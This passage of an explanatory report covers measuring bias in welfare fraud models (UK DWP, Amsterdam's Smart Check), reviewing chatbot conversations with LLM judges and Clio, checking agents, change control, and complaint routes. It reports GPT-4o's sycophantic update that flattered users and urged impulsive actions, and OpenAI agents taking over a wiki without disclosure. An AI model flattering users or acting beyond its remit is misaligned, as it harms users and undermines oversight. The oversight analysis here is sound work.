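where p is the share of applications that are fraudulent and w is the wrongful share of flags. If p differs between two groups, a model that catches some fraud and makes some wrongful flags can't have the same sensitivity, the same w and the same false positive rate for both. Lighthouse Reports goes further and claims that reducing a gap by one definition always increases it by another. The formula doesn't imply that, since a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

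The agency therefore has to choose its measure according to the harm that errors cause. Its flags stop honest people's payments, so the false positive rate is the best main measure, alongside severity. The share of flags that are wrong matters more if the worry is that the agency investigates some people on weaker grounds than others. Missed cases matter most when a flag brings help. Roy and colleagues choose that measure for models that predict hospital readmission, because a patient the model misses goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly wastes staff time.

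All these measures depend on the investigators' verdicts. If investigators are harsher on single parents and record the parents' paperwork errors as fraud, a smaller share of the flags on single parents counts as wrongful, and the model looks fairer to that group than it is. The agency's second check of closed files should therefore compare groups.

### Group differences in a live UK system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to screen requests for advances, which support people until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main UK welfare benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, counting a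 referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
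| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers it a good sign if how often the model refers a group and how often it is right about that group move in the same direction. The model referred older claimants more often but was right about them less often. DWP decided to retrain the model, but it judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal and kept it running in the meantime.

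The results look worse by other measures. The model was about equally accurate when it referred UK and non-UK nationals, but it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. A non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to have a legitimate request held up. A referral of a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant, yet DWP also counts the result for couples as good because both of their figures are below 1. If staff refused more than about 21% of the single claimants the model referred, couples faced wrongful referrals more often than single claimants.

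The delays seem to have been short. People whom the model referred and staff then approved waited a median of one day, while people who faced no fraud check were paid the same day. A one-day wait is far milder than a month without money, but the median doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into the model and took no further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP showed the IMA evidence, some of it classified, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This evidence doesn't explain the gap in referrals, because a model can treat nationalities differently through inputs correlated with nationality.

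### How long a small group must wait for an answer

Suppose the invented agency wants to know whether the wrongful share of flags has risen from 60% to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of flags it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142.

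The whole agency raises 142 flags in under two weeks. It raises 8 a week on disabled applicants, so reaching 142 for that group takes about 18 weeks, and the last investigations take another six weeks to close. By then, the rise would have led to about 19 extra wrongful flags on disabled applicants.

The agency would need only about 20 flags, or less than three weeks of data, to detect a larger rise, from 60% to 85%. But comparing two small groups takes longer, because chance affects both figures. If each group had 8 flags a week, the agency would need about 280 flags from each, or 35 weeks of data, to detect a difference between 60% and 70%.

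Missed cases are even harder to measure. Roy and colleagues point out that the relevant sample size is the number of true cases in the smaller group, not the number of people in it. The invented agency's random checks found only 12 missed frauds in a year, too few to show much about any one group.

A result of "no significant difference" can therefore mean, according to Roy and colleagues, that the groups really do fare alike, that the test looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small. They also showed that the second problem can easily go unnoticed. They used simulated patients to check one of their tests, which is meant to identify why a model treats groups differently. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly, but when they gave it the wrong inputs to examine, it recovered none of 48 cases and its output did not indicate the failure.

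The agency can at least alert readers to the third possibility by reporting the smallest change it could have detected. After eight weeks, it could reliably detect a rise to about 75% among disabled applicants, but not a rise to 70%.

### What to do about groups too small to measure

The simplest option is to combine several weeks of data. An 18-week rolling average would give the agency enough flags, but it would respond slowly. If the wrongful share jumped from 60% to 70%, the average would reach only 65% after nine weeks of results. A CUSUM chart for the group would avoid some of this delay.

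A hierarchical estimate borrows information from other groups. It assumes that groups differ somewhat but not wildly, and it pulls each group's figure towards the overall rate, most strongly for the smallest groups:

estimate = (n × group rate + m × overall rate) / (n + m).

Here n is the group's number of flags, and m is larger when groups usually have similar rates. If the true rates of different groups typically lie within about 5 percentage points of 60%, m is about 95. If 48 of 64 flags on disabled applicants are wrongful (75%), the estimate is then 66%. The adjustment keeps the agency from overreacting to a few unlucky weeks, but it can hide serious harm, since a group with a measured rate of 85% would appear to have a rate of 70%. The agency should therefore report the unadjusted rate as well.

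Targeted sampling directs more checks to groups with little data. The agency rechecks ten randomly chosen closed investigations a week, and on average fewer than one of them concerns a disabled applicant. If it reserved four of the ten for disabled applicants, it would recheck 72 of their files in 18 weeks instead of about 14. It would then have to weight the results when calculating an overall error rate. Rechecking files, unlike opening more random investigations, puts no extra burden on disabled applicants.

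With only 8 flags a week, someone could also read every file and ask the applicants what happened to them. This can reveal the cause of an error, such as a form that makes disability payments look like undeclared income, though it can't establish a rate. It can also reveal how severe the harm is, including fear that a count of days without payment would miss. Amnesty International, a human rights group, interviewed people subject to fraud checks in Denmark's welfare system. One of them compared the experience to "sitting at the end of the gun", according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

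Reports from affected people can also point to a group that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a non-profit that collects complaints and demographic details from a bank's loan applicants and looks for a subgroup with a disproportionate share of harm.

### When nobody has recorded the trait

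An agency often doesn't know which applicants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority. Age was the only trait protected by British equality law that DWP could analyse, because claimants give their date of birth. DWP asks claimants about other traits, but the questions are optional. It uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Too few of the people the model referred had answered.

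The invented agency could get more answers by using a separate form and promising that caseworkers will never see it. It should send the form soon after people apply, since those who give up during an investigation are unlikely to reply later. Even then, the people who most distrust the agency may leave the form blank, and they could be the ones the agency has treated worst.

Some organisations use a proxy instead, such as surname or neighbourhood for ethnicity. Proxies usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the wrongful share of flags is 75% for a minority and 60% for everyone else, but only 70% of the people the proxy assigns to the minority belong to it. The measured rate for that group would be 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 60%, or 70.5%, so about a third of the gap disappears. Proxies can also exaggerate a gap. If a proxy mainly picks out minority applicants in poor neighbourhoods,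 it may mix the effect of poverty with that of ethnicity.

People can also disagree about whether one trait is a proxy for another. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the UK civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, treats DWP's figures on nationality, relationship status and illness as evidence about ethnicity, marital status and disability. DWP rejects this because, for example, a couple who claim together may not be married, and an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. But according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, DWP's own analysis from February 2024 had described such traits as protected characteristics and found significant disparities for all of them.

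In the EU, a deployer that needs data on ethnicity or health to check for bias can rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added. The invented agency would have to meet all of these conditions, among others:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the agency protects people's identities, for example by replacing names with codes;
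- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the agency deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- it records why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to use a trusted third party, such as an outside auditor. The auditor can instead write the tests for the agency to run. For example, journalists at Lighthouse Reports designed tests that Amsterdam ran on applicants' records, and the city returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

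The agency could also send its list of flags to a statistics office that already holds data on ethnicity. The office would return totals for each group, so individual ethnicity records would never leave it. The agency would still need a legal basis for sharing the flags.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had more group data than most cities when it tested Smart Check, its welfare model. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, but knew other facts might be correlated with them.

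The city's main measure of fairness was the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and it thought the share of flags that were wrong focused too much on efficiency. The measure is also practical because it doesn't require anyone to find out which unflagged applications were legitimate.

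The choice of error measure affected which group seemed worse off. According to Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. But 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

The table below shows which groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage, based on accounts by Lighthouse Reports and the Pulitzer Center.

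| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, tested on applications from 2021 and 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

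Lighthouse Reports found that the correction also widened the gap in the wrongful share of flags and increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who already faced more wrongful flags than other applicants. The city told the journalists that it had not checked for differences between parents and other people.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, stated that the corrected model treated groups more equally than the caseworkers' existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the spring and summer of 2023, the city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model and monitored whether it was unbiased and detected problems better than caseworkers did.

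Investigations probably rose during the pilot because the cutoff was too low. More than half of the model's training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the cutoff. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people in a pilot with equal numbers of men and women, a 22% difference would mean 55 women and 45 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

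This may be why openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis as inconclusive while the journalists describe a new bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing.

Because of this uncertainty, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the project in late November 2023 instead. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Earlier in November, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city, had recommended stopping. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the model. The council agreed to the decision the following April.

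One view is that reassessment worked as it should here. The city measured the bias of its existing process, forecast that the model would be fairer, checked that forecast on a limited number of live cases, and stopped when it could not confirm the forecast. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, far less than a national scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud.

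Critics think the pilot should never have begun. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. It argued that using personal data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the project. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, raises the more general problem that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. A live pilot can therefore reveal bias only by exposing real applicants to it.

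The monitoring limited the harm, but the council's main objection didn't depend on its findings. Amsterdam could have decided whether the checks were proportionate before it scored any live applications. Stopping also didn't address the caseworkers' bias. By June 2025, the city had promised a report on that bias and postponed the report several times.

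## Checking chatbot and agent output, and testing updates

The hypothetical benefits agency's fraud model either flags an application or doesn't, and an investigation eventually shows whether each flag was right. Suppose the agency also adds a chatbot to its website that answers applicants' questions in 100,000 conversations a month. Nobody investigates these conversations, and there is no single right answer to compare them with. A reply can be accurate and still be so discouraging that an eligible person gives up.

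Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems can also behave differently, sometimes vastly so, under the same input conditions. Established guidance offers limited help because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and deal with narrower ones.

Some harms don't appear in any single conversation. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the examples of emotional dependency and loss of skills, which build up over months of use. It argues that a fixed test of content before release can't detect such harms even in principle.

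### Choosing which conversations to read

Suppose the invented agency's staff read 300 random conversations and find nothing harmful. If 1% of all conversations were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to about 1,000 harmful conversations a month.

Finding no failures in n random cases puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, staff would have to read 30,000 random conversations and find no failures. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of work.

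Risk-weighted sampling finds more harm for the same effort. Suppose 150 of the month's 100,000 conversations are harmful, and 100 of those are among the 5,000 in which someone mentions debt, eviction or a stopped payment. A random sample of 500 would contain no harmful conversations almost half the time. If staff instead read 400 of the 5,000 sensitive conversations and 100 of the others, they should find about eight harmful ones.

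These eight cases would help the agency understand what goes wrong, but it would learn little from the sample about the other 95,000 conversations. If it found no harm in 100 of them, the upper limit on the share that are harmful would still be about 3%, or nearly 3,000 conversations. The agency would also need some purely random sampling, especially to find harms where nobody expected them.

To look for harm that builds up, the agency has to sample people rather than conversations. With their consent, it could follow 200 regular users for six months, read all their conversations and ask whether they still contact a human adviser. Williams and Scurrell suggest measures such as how often people return and how long they take to stop. A random sample of conversations mostly represents heavy users, because someone who has 50 conversations a month is 50 times as likely to appear in it as someone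 who has one.

### Human reviewers

Reviewers need written criteria, with examples of replies that pass and fail. Two reviewers should also judge some of the same conversations independently, so the agency can check whether they interpret the criteria the same way.

The percentage of conversations on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose both read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as harmful, but only five are on both lists. They agree on 97% of the conversations but disagree on 30 of the 35 that at least one of them marked. The agency should report both figures and have the reviewers discuss the disputed cases.

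People can't read every conversation, and reading distressing ones all day can harm reviewers. Many operators therefore use a language model as an automated judge that applies written criteria to every conversation. Rao and colleagues list how best to balance automated and human checks as one of the field's open questions.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the invented agency's judge flags 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). Suppose also that 0.15% of conversations are actually harmful, which is similar to OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations suggest suicidal planning.

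| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 1.13% of conversations, more than seven times the true rate of harm, and only 12% of its flags are right. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation between the share flagged, p, and the true prevalence, θ:

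p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the invented agency, this is (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%, the correct rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of cases that both people and the judge have labelled.

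When harm is rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the agency believed that its judge's specificity was 98.9% instead of 99%, the same flags would give

(0.01134 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.989 − 1) ≈ 0.04%.

An error of a tenth of a percentage point would make the estimate miss almost three-quarters of the harm. At an assumed 99.1%, the estimate would rise to 0.26%. At 98.8%, it would fall below zero, because the judge's false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the agency saw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers are similar. An operator that did the same should explain that zero may mean only that the harm is too rare for the judge to measure.

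Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. Its width depends on

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)².

Here n is the number of conversations judged, s₀ is specificity, s₁ is sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations in the calibration set. When θ is close to zero, the sensitivity term almost vanishes, so nearly all the labelling effort should go into harmless conversations. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge marks 30% of answers as correct, about 200 labelled cases are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. The invented agency would need people to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to know its judge's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points.

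Having people check the flags would take much less work. If staff read a random 300 of the month's 1,134 flags, they should find that about 36 are correct. Allowing for chance and for the 10% of harmful conversations that the judge misses, this puts the prevalence between about 0.10% and 0.20%. The agency still has to find out what share of harmful conversations the judge misses, but an error in that figure matters less. If the judge caught only 60% of harmful conversations, rather than 90%, the prevalence would be about 0.23%.

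*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to validate a judge of rare harms. The study used automated judges to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. The judge marked 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about being followed.

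The team compared the judge with a human labeller on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The judge's rating matched the human's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. But even if the two had agreed on all 50 conversations, the judge's false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, roughly two-thirds of the number it marked as severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates. The evidence that the harm exists, which comes from the examples, is stronger than the evidence for the percentage of conversations affected.

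The judge's error rates can also change when the chatbot changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models answer exam questions and other models judge the answers. He measured each judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge no better than chance and one for a perfect judge. One judge scored 0.64 on the first model's maths answers and 0.67 on the second's, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in biology, the comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. After an update, the invented agency should therefore have people label some of the new version's conversations before it trusts the judge's comparison with the old version.

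### Clio and the harms it misses

A judge looks only for harms that someone has described to it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had thought to look for, without having staff read the conversations. Clio works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
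2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster.
4. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, where they can colour them by attributes such as language or how often Claude refused a request.

Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private information. Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the invented agency could probably afford to run a similar tool every month.

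Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that reviewers would miss if they read one conversation at a time. In one cluster of conversations, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic turns off some of the privacy protections and can trace results back to accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

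Clio can also help find a judge's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared a model's score for how worrying each cluster was with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* monsters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Because Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's scores as correct, this comparison can't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

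Clustering revealed a similar error in the study by Sharma and colleagues. Their judge was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but it also flagged some conversations in which users made Claude call them "Master".

Clio has important blind spots:

- Rare cases. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for a single catastrophic reply.
- Intent. Someone can hide a harmful purpose or spread a task over several AI systems.
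- Effects. It doesn't show what people did after the conversation.
- Detail. The privacy protections can remove important clusters as well as personal information.

Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio can't prove that a harm is absent. They audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private details could still leak from such summaries. Operators should test these summaries for leaks before publishing them.

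### Checking agents

If the invented agency lets its chatbot act on applicants' records, reviewers have to check each action it takes as well as the text it writes. For example, when an applicant reports a new address, the chatbot might look up the record, change the address, recalculate the housing payment and send a letter. Its final message could be polite and correct even if the chatbot changed the wrong person's record.

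Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who samples single steps would find 99% of them correct and could miss how many tasks contain an error. The agency should therefore sample whole tasks and record every tool the agent used, what it changed and which permissions it had. Reviewers can then compare the records before and after the task instead of relying on the agent's account of what it did.

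Checking only the final result would miss some errors that matter. For example, an agent might finish its task correctly but open files it had no reason to read, or send someone the wrong letter before correcting the mistake.

### Controlling changes

Change control means deciding in advance how to record, test and release changes, and how to reverse them. An operator first needs to know which version produced each reply. For a chatbot, the version includes more than the model:

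- the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation;
- the documents and tools it can use;
- the filters that block some requests or replies;
- the settings that control how much its replies vary;
- the version of the automated judge, since a new judge can change the measured rate of harm by itself.

A product name may cover several changing parts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request and learns continuously from signals such as when users switch models. A record that listed only "GPT-5" would not show those changes.

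Before release, the operator runs regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The invented agency could keep a set of past failures and ordinary questions, and add every serious new failure to it. Because replies vary, one run of each question isn't enough. If a fault appears in 5% of replies, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it. With 60 runs, the agency would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agency should also withhold some questions from the provider, which might otherwise tune the chatbot to pass them.

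The next step is a staged release. The agency could give the new version to its own staff, then to a randomly chosen 1% of users, then to 10%, continuing only if results stay acceptable. Because these users are chosen at random, those still on the old version can serve as a comparison group. If the agency compared this month with last month instead, a change in benefit rules or in the mix of users could look like an effect of the update.

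Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when studying trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. But the increase was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Without a comparison group, the team could not tell how much the new models had contributed.

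A comparison group must be large enough to reveal rare harms. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful conversations at the invented agency from 0.15% to 0.30%. With a perfect judge, the agency would need about 12,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Its actual judge wrongly flags some harmless conversations in both groups, so the agency would need about 82,000 from each. If people checked every flag, about 14,000 from each version would be enough, and they would read only about 340 flagged conversations. A 1% release would supply 1,000 conversations a month, so it could reveal a gross failure but not a doubling of a rare harm.

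Rollback means returning to the previous version. It works only if the operator has kept that version, can still run it, and knows how to deal with anything the new version has changed, such as applicants' records. The agency should rehearse a rollback before it needs one. It should also expect some complaints about a rollback, since people can become attached to a particular version of a chatbot.

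These steps assume that the operator knows about the update. If a provider changes the model without telling anyone, the agency might discover it only through complaints. The agency could require notice in the contract and ask for a fixed version that the provider will not alter until an agreed date. It could also put the same 50 questions to the chatbot several times a day and have the judge score the answers. A sudden change in the scores would suggest an unannounced update, though it could also mean that the judge had changed.

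US law lets medical device manufacturers get certain changes approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes each intended modification, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need new approval.

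This arrangement lets manufacturers fix known problems quickly while a regulator still checks the tests and their pass marks. It suits a change such as retraining a scan-reading model on images from a new machine. Such a plan would be harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, because one update can alter its behaviour on thousands of subjects. The invented agency could still use the idea by agreeing with its provider which changes can go ahead after standard tests and which need the director's approval.

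### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

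OpenAI had used several of the checks described above. Its offline tests, which include maths, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. It had also given the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people. Measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that people liked the new version. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy.

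Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, and later called this the wrong decision. It also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, gives a somewhat different account. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

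The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Sharma and colleagues later found the same problem with Claude, whose users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A larger A/B test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI needed to measure the harm directly, such as by tracking how often the model endorsed a false belief or a reckless plan.

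User ratings may also have contributed to the problem. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In its second, it described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An operator that tests each change separately should therefore also test the combination it plans to release.

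OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that its behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would follow later on 29 April, as the technology news site The Decoder (2025) reported.

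OpenAI responded quickly, making its first correction about two days after the rollout ended and completing the rollback after about four. But it had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so an organisation that relied on ChatGPT would have had no warning to check its output more closely. The rollback did not completely remove the problem, because the March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder.

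On 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. It would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Later that year, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Readers can't work out from this relative reduction how many distressed people still received a poor reply.

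## Collecting complaints, appeals and incident reports

OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good, but ChatGPT's users soon found replies that encouraged people to stop taking their medication or agreed that the earth is flat. Some also noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks. Dai and colleagues propose a method for collecting such reports. They think these users caught the problems because the users knew from their own lives and work what a good answer would be.

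OpenAI noticed ChatGPT's flattery because posts about it spread online. They spread easily because the flattery affected almost everyone and the examples were often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT. These had been building for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI to those posts. An operator therefore needs ways for people to report harm that don't depend on a post going viral.

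### What logs leave out

The invented benefits agency's log might show that an applicant's payment stopped on 3 March and restarted on 14 April, but it wouldn't show that she missed her rent, that the agency's letter went to an old address, or that her "undeclared income" was a disability grant for her son. She knows all of this, and telling the agency about the grant could help it prevent the same mistake for other families.

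Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. In November 2025, OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and set up one of them incorrectly, so some audit records disappeared. A second fault disrupted OpenAI's monitoring, and it had no alert for a drop in the number of records. OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer and opened an incident on 19 February 2026.

### Designing the routes

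People can't easily report harm from a system they have never heard of. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*, from the agency that pays Australian benefits, explains how the agency uses AI and promises a review at least once a year. Public statements like this are useful to journalists and advice workers, but few applicants will look for them. When the invented agency writes to tell someone their payment has stopped, the letter should also explain that a model selected their application, that selection is not a finding of fraud, and how to object.

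The agency needs to handle both appeals, in which people ask it to change a decision, and complaints, in which they report a problem whether or not the decision was right. Someone who broke the rules can still have a valid complaint about waiting six weeks without money.

Each letter could carry a reference number that links a complaint to the application, the score and the model version in the log. People should be able to complain online, by phone, on paper or through an advice centre. A short form is better because, as Dai and colleagues warn, people may not report if it takes too much effort. The form needs room to describe a problem that developed over weeks as well as a single event. It could end with optional questions about characteristics such as age or disability.

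A person should decide every appeal. The reviewer should not have worked on the original case, and should read the evidence before seeing the model's score, because the score might influence the decision. They also need the authority to restart a payment the same day. If they record why they overturned each decision, the agency can find out whether one misread form is causing many of the errors.

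Some people harmed by a system never use it. Dai and colleagues suggest that an operator could accept reports from users' friends and family, or from people such as patients whose doctors use an AI tool. In one of their examples, someone reports that a chatbot has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks, which the partner might never complain about. At the invented agency, a landlord or a teacher might be the first to see that a family has no money. The agency can accept their reports without asking for a reference number or revealing anything about the applicant.

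Staff often know about a problem before managers act on it. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki for software developers. Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, writes that unnamed employees had known for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it. Caseworkers at the invented agency should be able to report a concern to someone outside their own chain of command, such as the outside auditor, without risking their jobs.

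Outside researchers can find problems that an operator has missed or kept quiet about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They also reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could investigate the incident because the wiki's history was public. Outsiders cannot see the invented agency's flags, so it should publish an address for reports of flaws, say which kinds of testing it permits, and commit to replying by a set date.

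### The Medicare portal breach

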